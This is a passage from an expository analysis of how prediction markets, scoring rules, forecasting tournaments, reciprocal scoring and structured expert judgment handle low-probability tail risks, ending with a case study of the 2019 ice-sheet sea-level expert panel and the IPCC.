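The gap was larger for extreme outcomes. When new tariffs raised fears about the American economy in 2025, Kalshi's prices implied much higher probabilities than surveys did that inflation would exceed 4% that year and that the economy would shrink. Neither happened. The gap may reflect professionals' reluctance to mention these risks, though that reluctance should be weaker in one of the surveys, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, because it is anonymous.

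Diercks and colleagues suggest that Kalshi's traders, many of them members of the public, may have had different beliefs, or that the prices included a risk premium. Someone who thinks a recession is 10% likely, and who might lose her job in one, could sensibly pay 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, because she would need the money more then. Over the whole sample, Kalshi's prices seem to have slightly overstated the chances of high inflation and high unemployment, which fits a risk premium.

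### The price of unlikely events

Gamblers often overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern economists call longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites evidence of it from more than 20,000 horse races and warns that a market can be accurate overall but badly calibrated at low prices.

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) looked for the bias in 588 million trades on Polymarket, another large prediction market, from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what buyers would have earned by holding every contract bought for less than 10 cents until it paid out or expired. Their estimate depends on how one averages the returns.

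| Method of averaging | Return on contracts below 10 cents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every market counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An election with a separate market for each candidate counts many times in the second row and only once in the third. The bias was clearest in politics, where buyers lost 46% of the money they spent on these contracts, and it didn't appear in sport. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also notes that some baseball and hockey betting markets have the opposite bias. Google's and Koch's markets slightly underpriced contracts that cost less than 20 cents.

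Small errors in probability can cause large losses. The average price on Polymarket, weighted by the number of contracts bought, was about 1.2 cents, and just under 1% of the contracts paid out. The buyers lost almost a fifth of their money, but a planner who read the price as a 1.2% chance would not have been seriously misled.

Some buyers may enjoy a cheap bet with a huge prize, and others may misjudge small probabilities. A third possible cause is the way a market combines opinions, which the economist Charles Manski analysed in 2006. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each and bet all of it. Ninety think a depression is 1% likely, and ten think it is 50% likely. The market settles at 10 cents, because at that price the ten traders' $1,000 buys 10,000 contracts and the others' $9,000 buys 10,000 opposing contracts at 90 cents. The price is ten times the median estimate of 1% and well above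 the average of 5.9%.

In this example the market probability of a depression is higher than most traders believe, but it does show the minority's view. An anonymous panel that published only its median would have reported 1%.

Thin trading also distorts prices. Diercks and colleagues found that few people trade Kalshi's contracts on extreme outcomes, so the latest price may be days old. Kalshi's prices also can't go below 1 cent, which makes a one-in-a-thousand event look at least ten times as likely as it is. On Polymarket, however, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of cheap contracts lost the most, 29% of their money, in the markets with the most previous trading, so thin trading doesn't explain the losses there.

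Betting against an unlikely event also ties up a lot of money for a small gain. On some Polymarket events, traders can use the same deposit to back several bets, which should make overpricing easier to correct. Yet buyers lost 26% on those events and 10% on the rest. The two groups contain different kinds of event, so this doesn't show that shared deposits make the bias worse. Every contract in these calculations had settled by March 2026, less than three and a half years after the data begin, and tying up money matters far more when a contract lasts for decades.

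### Bets that take decades

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in the next 20 years, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 10 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can buy the opposing contract for 90 cents, which has a 98% chance of paying $1. Her expected profit is 8 cents on a 90-cent investment, or about 0.4% a year. A savings account at 4% would turn her 90 cents into $1.97 over the same period. She therefore doesn't make the bet, and the price can stay at five times the true probability.

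A trader who can earn 4% elsewhere has no reason to bet against the event until its price passes 55 cents, or to bet on it until the price falls below 0.9 cents. Between those prices, well-informed traders who only want to make money will stay away, so the price depends on people who bet for entertainment or to make a point.

With one month left, correcting the same mistake would earn her almost 9% in that month, so she would do it quickly. A market's good record on next month's inflation is therefore weak evidence that its prices for the 2040s are accurate. An exchange can mostly solve this problem by paying interest on the money it holds. The trader would then earn the usual 4% plus a few tenths of a percentage point a year, although the 2% chance of losing her stake might still deter her.

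Paying interest on traders' stakes doesn't make prices reliable for catastrophes. Suppose an expert thinks a global catastrophe is 10% likely, but expects that nine times out of ten it would leave her dead or her winnings worthless. A contract that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens is worth only about 1 cent to her. This pushes the price down, while longshot bias and lost interest can keep it too high. A price of 3 cents could therefore come from traders who think the risk is negligible or from traders who think it is large.

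### The cost of shading a tail forecast

Scored tournaments avoid some of these problems because participants don't have to stake money. Organisers ask for probabilities and score them once the outcomes are known. Most use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but the expected penalty for misreporting the probability of an unlikely event differs greatly between them.

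Suppose an expert believes that a disaster is 5% likely but reports 1% to avoid looking alarmist. Her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0016, from 0.0475 to 0.0491, because the expected penalty for misreporting is the squared difference between her belief and her report. The penalty would be the same if she believed 50% and reported 46%, although that change hardly matters, while reporting 1% instead of 5% makes the disaster look one-fifth as likely.

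| What she believes | What she reports | Expected cost under the Brier score | Expected cost under the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.0025 | Unlimited |

If a tournament paid $100 for a perfect forecast and deducted $100 times the Brier score, reporting 1% instead of 5% would cost a forecaster 16 cents on average, which almost any worry about her reputation would outweigh.

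The logarithmic score is much better at discouraging misreports of small probabilities. The expected penalty for reporting 1% when one believes 5% is about 13 times the penalty for reporting 46% when one believes 50%. But a forecaster who reports 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so organisers need to cap the penalty. A single rare event can also decide the whole ranking.

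Ford's and Koch's markets had this stronger incentive because an automated trader set the prices using a rule based on the logarithmic score. An employee who moved a price from 1% to 5%, and was right that the chance was 5%, could expect to gain 0.041 times an amount the organisers chose, or about $4 if they chose $100.

Under either score, a forecaster may shade her forecasts for a long time before it hurts her. Suppose two experts answer ten unrelated questions about events that each have a 5% chance of happening. One honestly reports 5% every time and the other reports 1%. There is a 60% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the expert who reported 1% scores better and her shading looks like skill to anyone who checks the scores.

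### Prizes for the best forecaster

Many tournaments give a prize to whoever has the best score. As theory predicts for contests, this gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, even when the score itself rewards honesty. Suppose 100 forecasters compete on a single event that they all think is 5% likely. If everyone else reports 5%, a forecaster who reports 4% wins outright unless the event happens. Her rivals can then report even lower numbers, until they all report 0%. At that point, someone who switches to 100% has a 5% chance of winning the whole prize, which is better than sharing it with 99 others.

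Suppose 100 forecasters competing for a prize all believe an event has a 5% chance of happening. Once 95 of them report 0% and five report 100%, nobody gains by switching. The average forecast is still 5%, but the median is zero and nobody has reported their actual belief. A prize meant to reward accuracy can therefore lower most forecasts of unlikely events instead of raising them. Forecasters have less room to gamble this way in contests with many questions.

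Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a solution in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). The organisers hold a separate lottery for each question. Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which then rises or falls in proportion to the gap between her score and her rivals' average. Whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize. Because a small improvement in her score now slightly improves her chances, a forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

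Google converted the play money in its prediction markets into raffle tickets, because a prize for the richest trader would have made bets on unlikely events too attractive.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that their lotteries reward honesty if the forecaster considers the questions independent, and that the best forecaster becomes very likely to win as the number of questions grows. But tail scenarios are often related, like the four AI results in the 2022 tournament.

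The lotteries also can't make the underlying score any stricter. Suppose they use the Brier score, and 99 rivals report a 0% chance of a disaster that one forecaster thinks is 5% likely. If she also reports 0%, her chance of winning the lottery for that event is 1%. If she reports 5%, it is 1.0025%. The lotteries remove the reward for exaggeration, but they give her hardly any reason to be the only forecaster who reports the risk.

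### Paying people to predict other forecasters

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock and two co-authors (2022) argue that ordinary tournaments are badly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A tournament can't promptly pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, for example. They recommend adding reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. As soon as the forecasts are in, organisers can pay each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast.

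Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the reasoning using a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If every forecaster expects the other team to look for the truth, her best guess about their answer is her best guess about the truth.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions that would soon have answers. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and asked them to forecast ten numbers for 30 June, such as the oil price, COVID-19 cases in New York and the temperature in Sydney. The first group competed for prizes based on what happened, the second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by a random draw. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. People predicting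 the superforecasters' answers were thus about as accurate as people predicting the outcomes, and both did better than the third group.

These results concern participants' middle estimates. Karger and colleagues also asked each participant for four other points in their range of possible outcomes, including a number they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below and one they thought it had a 5% chance of exceeding. On a measure that included these points, the group predicting outcomes did somewhat better than the group predicting superforecasters' forecasts.

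That measure is a poor test of tail forecasts, though, because it added up the squared distances between the outcome and all five numbers. An honest low estimate should be some way below the outcome. In the growth example, the economist expects 4%, and her honest low estimate is about 1.7%. If she gave 4% as her low estimate too, its expected penalty would fall from 7.4 to 2. The measure favors narrow ranges, and the group predicting outcomes gave narrower typical ranges on eight of the ten questions and equal ones on the other two. The trial therefore shows that reciprocal scoring can produce good central forecasts, but not that it produces honest tail forecasts.

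The second test, in the summer of 2020, came closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change that number. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. This shows that the method gives stable answers, but not that the answers are correct, since both teams could have arrived at the same conventional view.

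The forecasters predicted too few deaths. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The count had reached almost 317,000 by 29 September. Most of the shortfall was probably honest error, since forecasting the second year of a new pandemic is extremely hard. Karger and colleagues also had no comparison team paid according to the outcome.

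### The return of conformity

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for agreeing with their peers, so it could bring back the pressure to conform that anonymity was meant to remove. Karger and colleagues asked the COVID-19 forecasters about this in an anonymous survey. Of the 19 who replied, 12 said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it was inaccurate. Three had held back information they thought the other team lacked.

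In the growth example, the public figure is 2% and the economist's honest forecast is 4%. She expects her peers' private evidence to centre on 4%. If they are honest, they will average it with the public figure and publish about 3%, so she would score best under reciprocal scoring by saying 3%. But her peers can work this out too, so the forecasts move towards 2%, much as they did when readers learned to correct for shading. The forecasters could end up repeating the public figure and revealing none of their private evidence.

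Karger and colleagues find, more hopefully, that forecasters in their model report exactly what their evidence suggests. But they assume that nobody has a prior expectation about the answer, so there is no public estimate for forecasters to converge on. They also assume that forecasters care to some extent about the truth, which helps keep reports close to the evidence even when there is a public estimate. If the economist and her peers cared about accuracy as much as about matching one another, she would report about 3.3%.

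To deal with private information, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they know. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody finds it, so a forecaster on the other team can safely take the article into account. This works for facts that anyone might come across, but it doesn't help an expert who draws a much more alarming conclusion than everyone else from the same articles. She could try to persuade her teammates, but the other team wouldn't hear her arguments, and she would again have to defend an extreme forecast in front of colleagues.

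## Tests of structured expert judgment

Structured expert judgment tests forecasters against facts, while reciprocal scoring measures only how closely they agree with one another. Organisers ask experts questions from their own field that already have answers, or soon will. When they combine forecasts about something nobody can yet check, they give more weight to the experts who did well on those questions. The reward for accuracy is this extra influence instead of prize money. Experts also have to state ranges, so an extreme forecast can show up even if everyone's best guess is the same.

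In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise how experts are questioned, and found that its experts disagreed widely. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed scoring experts to decide how much to rely on each. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), more than a hundred panels have used the resulting procedure, called the classical model, on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking.

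### How the classical model works

For each question, an expert gives a low number, her median and a high number. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the low number and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one, so the two form her 90% range. The economist in the growth example would answer 1.7%, 4% and 6.3%.

Experts answer test questions as well as the target questions that organisers want answered. In one study of the Great Lakes, nine experts were tested on their estimates of 2006 fish catches and sport fishing spending, which they gave before government agencies had published the figures. The target questions included what the catches would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species, which nobody can observe. Organisers avoid using general knowledge questions as tests, because experts answer them no better than other people do and the results don't predict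 how well experts will do in their own field.

If an expert's ranges are right, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above her highest number. Her accuracy (or calibration) score depends on how far the actual counts are from these shares. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives the formulas. For each band, organisers divide the actual share of answers by the expected share, take the natural logarithm, and multiply it by the actual share. They then add up the four results and, with ten questions, multiply the total by 20. For counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, this gives 20 × (0.4 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.6 × ln(0.3/0.45)), or about 6.2. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 6.2 about 10% of the time, so the score is 0.10.

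An expert could get a respectable accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so organisers also score informativeness. They compare her answers with an even spread over the full range of the panel's values, widened by a small margin, and give her a higher score if her answers are more concentrated. They then multiply the two scores.

The table shows what happens if the economist narrows her ranges to look confident. It covers ten questions like the one about growth, with the even spread from −5% to 11%, including the margin.

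| Width of her ranges | Answers in each band, lowest to highest | Accuracy | Informativeness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Half as wide | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| About 15% as wide | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.5 | 0.00001 |

Halving her ranges lowers her combined score by almost 80%, so she loses most of her influence. Excessive caution carries a smaller penalty. If her ranges were so wide that all ten answers fell inside them, five on each side of her medians, she would still score 0.55 for accuracy.

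With only ten questions, the accuracy score is better treated as a grade than as an exact probability. Colson and Cooke calculate that a well-calibrated expert has about a 1% chance that four or more of ten answers will fall outside her ranges, yet the expert in the middle row, with four outside, scores 0.10.

Experts below a minimum accuracy score get no weight. With this cutoff, the method is a proper scoring rule in the long run, so an expert who wants the most weight should give her honest ranges on the test questions.

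### Combining the answers

The way organisers combine experts' ranges can change how much a lone extreme forecast affects the result. Suppose ten experts forecast sea-level rise. Nine give 1 metre as their 95% value and see no chance of more than 2 metres. The tenth has a median of 2 metres and a 95% value of 4 metres. The classical model averages probabilities, so with equal weights the panel gives a 5% chance of more than 2 metres, and its combined 95% value is 2 metres. Averaging the ten 95% values instead would give 1.3 metres, and taking their median would give 1 metre.

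Suppose only two experts pass the test and get equal weight. If the worried expert is one of them, the panel gives a 25% chance of more than 2 metres, but if she fails, it gives a zero chance. Her influence depends on her test results, not on what her colleagues think of her.

That could be an advantage for an expert with unpopular views. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with how well the experts answered the questions. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them also sometimes produced inaccurate combined forecasts.

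### Results from past panels

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Of the 320 experts who had answered all their test questions, only 87 scored above 0.05 for accuracy. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

The review doesn't report how often the experts' 90% ranges contained the true answer, but the scores allow a rough estimate. With ten questions, the most common number, an expert whose ranges miss five answers scores about 0.014 if the misses are split between too high and too low, and one whose ranges miss six scores about 0.002. A score below 0.005 therefore usually means that the ranges contained only around half the answers, which matches the worst results that Soll and colleagues reported for people in general. Few experts would choose to look this inaccurate on questions whose answers would soon be known, so the ranges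 were probably too narrow mostly because of overprecision.

Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 31 of the 33 studies, mainly because its ranges were narrower. It was more informative in 32 studies and more accurate in 26, but equal weighting was rarely inaccurate, and its lowest accuracy score was 0.04. By contrast, averaging the experts' 5%, 50% and 95% values gave accuracy scores below 0.05 in 18 studies. So organisers who mainly want to avoid missing a tail scenario can do fairly well by averaging the experts' probabilities with equal weights. *The Classical Model* notes that equal weights often perform well for central estimates too.

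Performance weighting can make a panel's forecast depend on one or two people. In 13 of the 33 studies, the version that organisers use most often gave all the weight to one person. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* (2024), nine participants estimated the chance that elderly patients would die within 30 days. Only two of them, both surgical residents, had good accuracy scores, and together they received 93% of the weight. Across the cases, the combined estimates fell from 21–63% under equal weights to 12–51% under performance weights. If the residents were right, the weighting corrected estimates that were too high, but the test questions alone can't prove that they were right.

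### Disputes over validation

The comparison of 31 studies with two is flawed because organisers used the same questions to choose the weights and to grade the result, a problem Robert Clemen raised in 2008. Ideally, researchers would grade the forecasts on the target questions, but panels usually meet because nobody can get the answers to those questions. Researchers later learned some of the answers in only two of 45 earlier studies, and in none of the 33.

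Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the test questions and test those weights on the rest. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) did this for the 33 studies, and performance weighting performed better in 26. This is good evidence that people who do well on some test questions tend to do well on similar ones, but weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. Cooke invented the weighting method he was evaluating, although he and Louis Goossens published the earlier data so that others could check it.

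Performance weighting had a smaller advantage in a large study for the World Health Organization, in which 73 experts in 112 overlapping panels estimated how much illness comes from different foods. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weighting had the higher combined score in 62% of cases, but equal weighting was slightly more accurate. Colson and Cooke suggest that the experts may have done worse than usual because organisers questioned them remotely.

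None of these studies tests whether the experts were candid, because the researchers had no independent record of what the experts believed. Colson and Cooke acknowledge this, citing Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues, who pointed out that asking people is the only way to learn their beliefs.

### Discussion with private answers

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private answers with a group discussion. Each expert first researches the question alone, then gives her lowest and highest plausible values, her best guess, and her confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses why they differ. Experts revise their answers in private, and the organisers combine them mathematically. Unlike in some versions of Delphi, the discussion isn't meant to produce agreement.

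In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a trial in which 76 people, in eight groups, forecast 14 measurable quantities on the Great Barrier Reef. Combined group answers almost always beat individual ones, and answers improved further after discussion. As in the early Delphi experiments, participants had little reason to hide what they thought. An expert with an unusual view can submit her estimate anonymously, but arguing for it may reveal that it is hers.

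### Ice sheets and sea level

The best-known recent use of Cooke's method on a tail scenario concerns the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets. Some climate scientists had suggested that official reports understated their colleagues' private fears, and the physics was uncertain enough for experts to disagree by metres about sea-level rise.

For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues questioned 22 ice-sheet specialists in early 2018, 13 at a workshop in Washington and nine near London. The experts discussed the questions together, then answered individually and privately. There were 16 test questions. For one such question, a similar panel in 2012 had to estimate how much ice Iceland's main ice caps gained or lost in a particular year.

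For the targets, experts gave ranges for snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They gave one set of ranges for warming of 2°C by 2100 and another for 5°C. They also estimated how likely the extremes were to occur together. For example, if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeded an expert's 95% value, she had to say how likely melting was to exceed its 95% value too. Without this question, organisers might treat the extremes as independent, which would make a very large total look almost impossible. Allowing for these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

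On the second day, the experts saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, but few did. Eight experts had accuracy scores above the chosen cutoff of 0.01, and the main forecast combines their answers. The table gives that forecast for 2100, first for the ice sheets alone and then with other causes of sea-level rise added from existing projections.

| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets: median | Ice sheets: 95% value | All causes: median | All causes: 95% value |
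|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm | 69 cm | 126 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm | 111 cm | 238 cm |

The forecast is skewed toward high values. With 5°C of warming, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise is 127 cm above the median, while the 5th percentile is only 44 cm below it.

### From the panel to the IPCC

The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range of 6 to 35 cm for the ice sheets' contribution under high emissions. The panel's 178 cm is about five times the top of that range, partly because the IPCC's range stopped at the 83rd percentile, which leaves a 17% chance of a higher outcome. When Bamber and colleagues used the same percentile and adjusted for temperature, the panel's figure was 94 cm, still almost three times the IPCC's.

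The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021) used the panel's answers, but not in its main forecast. For very high emissions, its likely range for total sea-level rise by 2100 was about 0.6 to 1.0 metres, based on processes that it judged models could represent with at least medium confidence. A second, low-confidence range of about 0.6 to 1.6 metres also drew on the panel and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. The 1.6 metres came from the panel, while the cliff model's equivalent figure was about 1.2 metres.

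The panel's answers imply about a 17% chance of more than 1.6 metres under those emissions. The IPCC published that percentile but did not endorse it as its own estimate of the likelihood. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) defend this choice in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, arguing that when reasonable methods give very different probabilities, a single probability hides the disagreement. Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer had also worked on the panel study. They and their colleagues note that the first three IPCC assessments left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables, so the 2021 tables at least gave planners the high-end estimates. Planners who need to know whether the risk of exceeding 1.6 metres is 17% or 1% must still decide which estimate to trust.

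*Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (2024) later combined model-based and expert projections into a single set of probabilities. Its 95th percentile for 2100 under high emissions was 1.9 metres, lower than the panel's 2.4 metres but far above the IPCC's likely range.

### Why the tail was wider

Privacy might explain the panel's high numbers. The published study lists the participants but identifies their answers only by expert number, so a glaciologist could give a frightening figure without being publicly linked to it. But nobody asked a comparable group to answer under their own names. Scientists had also already published forecasts this high, with 95% values of up to 2.4 metres for high emissions in papers since the 2013 report. Robert DeConto, who sat on the American panel, had co-written the best-known paper on collapsing ice cliffs. Because such forecasts were already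 in print, any suppression would have hidden only how many experts took them seriously.

The format of the question explains part of the gap with the IPCC. The panel's own figure for 5°C of warming rises from 112 cm at the 83rd percentile to 178 cm at the 95th. The IPCC's 2013 authors could have given extreme outcomes the same probability as the panel did without showing it, because their likely range excluded those outcomes. But the format can't explain why the panel's figure was nearly three times the IPCC's at the same percentile.

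Weighting did not create the tail, since the ranges became wider when Bamber and colleagues gave the eight experts equal weight. In an earlier exercise with nine experts and 3°C of warming, the 95% value for the ice sheets was 112 cm with equal weights and 72 cm when two experts had all the weight. The organisers' choice of cutoff mattered a little in 2018, because a stricter one would have left two experts and narrowed the range moderately.

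New science best explains why the 2018 panel's numbers were higher than those of the 2012 panel, which also used Cooke's method. The 2012 panel gave a 95% value of 84 cm for about 3.5°C of warming. On a comparable basis, the 2018 panel gave 73 cm for 2°C and 170 cm for 5°C, which suggests around 120 cm for 3.5°C. The comparison is rough because the targets weren't identical. Between the two panels, researchers proposed that ice cliffs could collapse, studied how Antarctica responded to past warm periods and measured faster losses from Greenland. By 2018, 18 of the 22 experts attributed Greenland's accelerating losses largely or entirely to outside causes such as warming, rather than natural variability, a significant shift from 2012. Bamber and colleagues think these developments explain the higher numbers. What experts felt able to say could also have changed over those six years, but there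 is no direct evidence that it did.

### Experts, test questions and unchecked tails

The organisers invited 31 experts, of whom four couldn't attend and five declined. Specialists who think nobody can put a probability on Antarctic collapse may have been more likely to decline. The organisers also excluded two sets of answers because the experts had misunderstood the questions or baseline figures. Of the eight experts whose answers received weight in the combined forecast, six came from the American workshop. The two workshops still broadly agreed, and removing any one expert made little difference to the combined forecast's scores.

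A more serious problem is that the test questions may not measure the skill the forecast requires. Estimating a past year's snowfall on a glacier takes knowledge of measurements and a sense of one's own uncertainty. Forecasting whether the West Antarctic ice sheet will become unstable also takes a correct theory of how ice breaks, so a specialist could be good at one and bad at the other. Colson and Cooke accept that people who doubt that the test questions are relevant will reject the weights.

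The test also does little to discourage suppression on the target question. An expert could give honest ranges for Iceland's ice caps, earn a high weight, and then trim her 95% value for Antarctica to avoid looking alarmist. Bamber and colleagues weighted the experts by their test answers alone, so trimming would not lower her weight. In some other panels, an expert's weight also rises when she gives a narrower range on the target question, so an accurate expert who widens her range to include a catastrophe loses influence on that question.

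Ten test questions are too few to reveal much about tails. If the true chance of exceeding an expert's 95th percentile is 10%, twice what she claims, there is still a 35% chance that none of the ten answers will exceed it. Checking a claimed 1% chance would take hundreds of questions. A forecast of sea level in 2100 can be checked against only one outcome, although measurements before then will help.

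Experts don't state probabilities for values above their 95% value. The software spreads each expert's last 5% evenly between that value and a point slightly above the highest number anyone on the panel gave. A panel's 99% value therefore depends partly on this rule, and an outcome that one expert considers a 1% possibility may lie outside the range. Bamber and colleagues asked whether any scenarios above the 95% values deserved attention, but they asked for descriptions, not probabilities.
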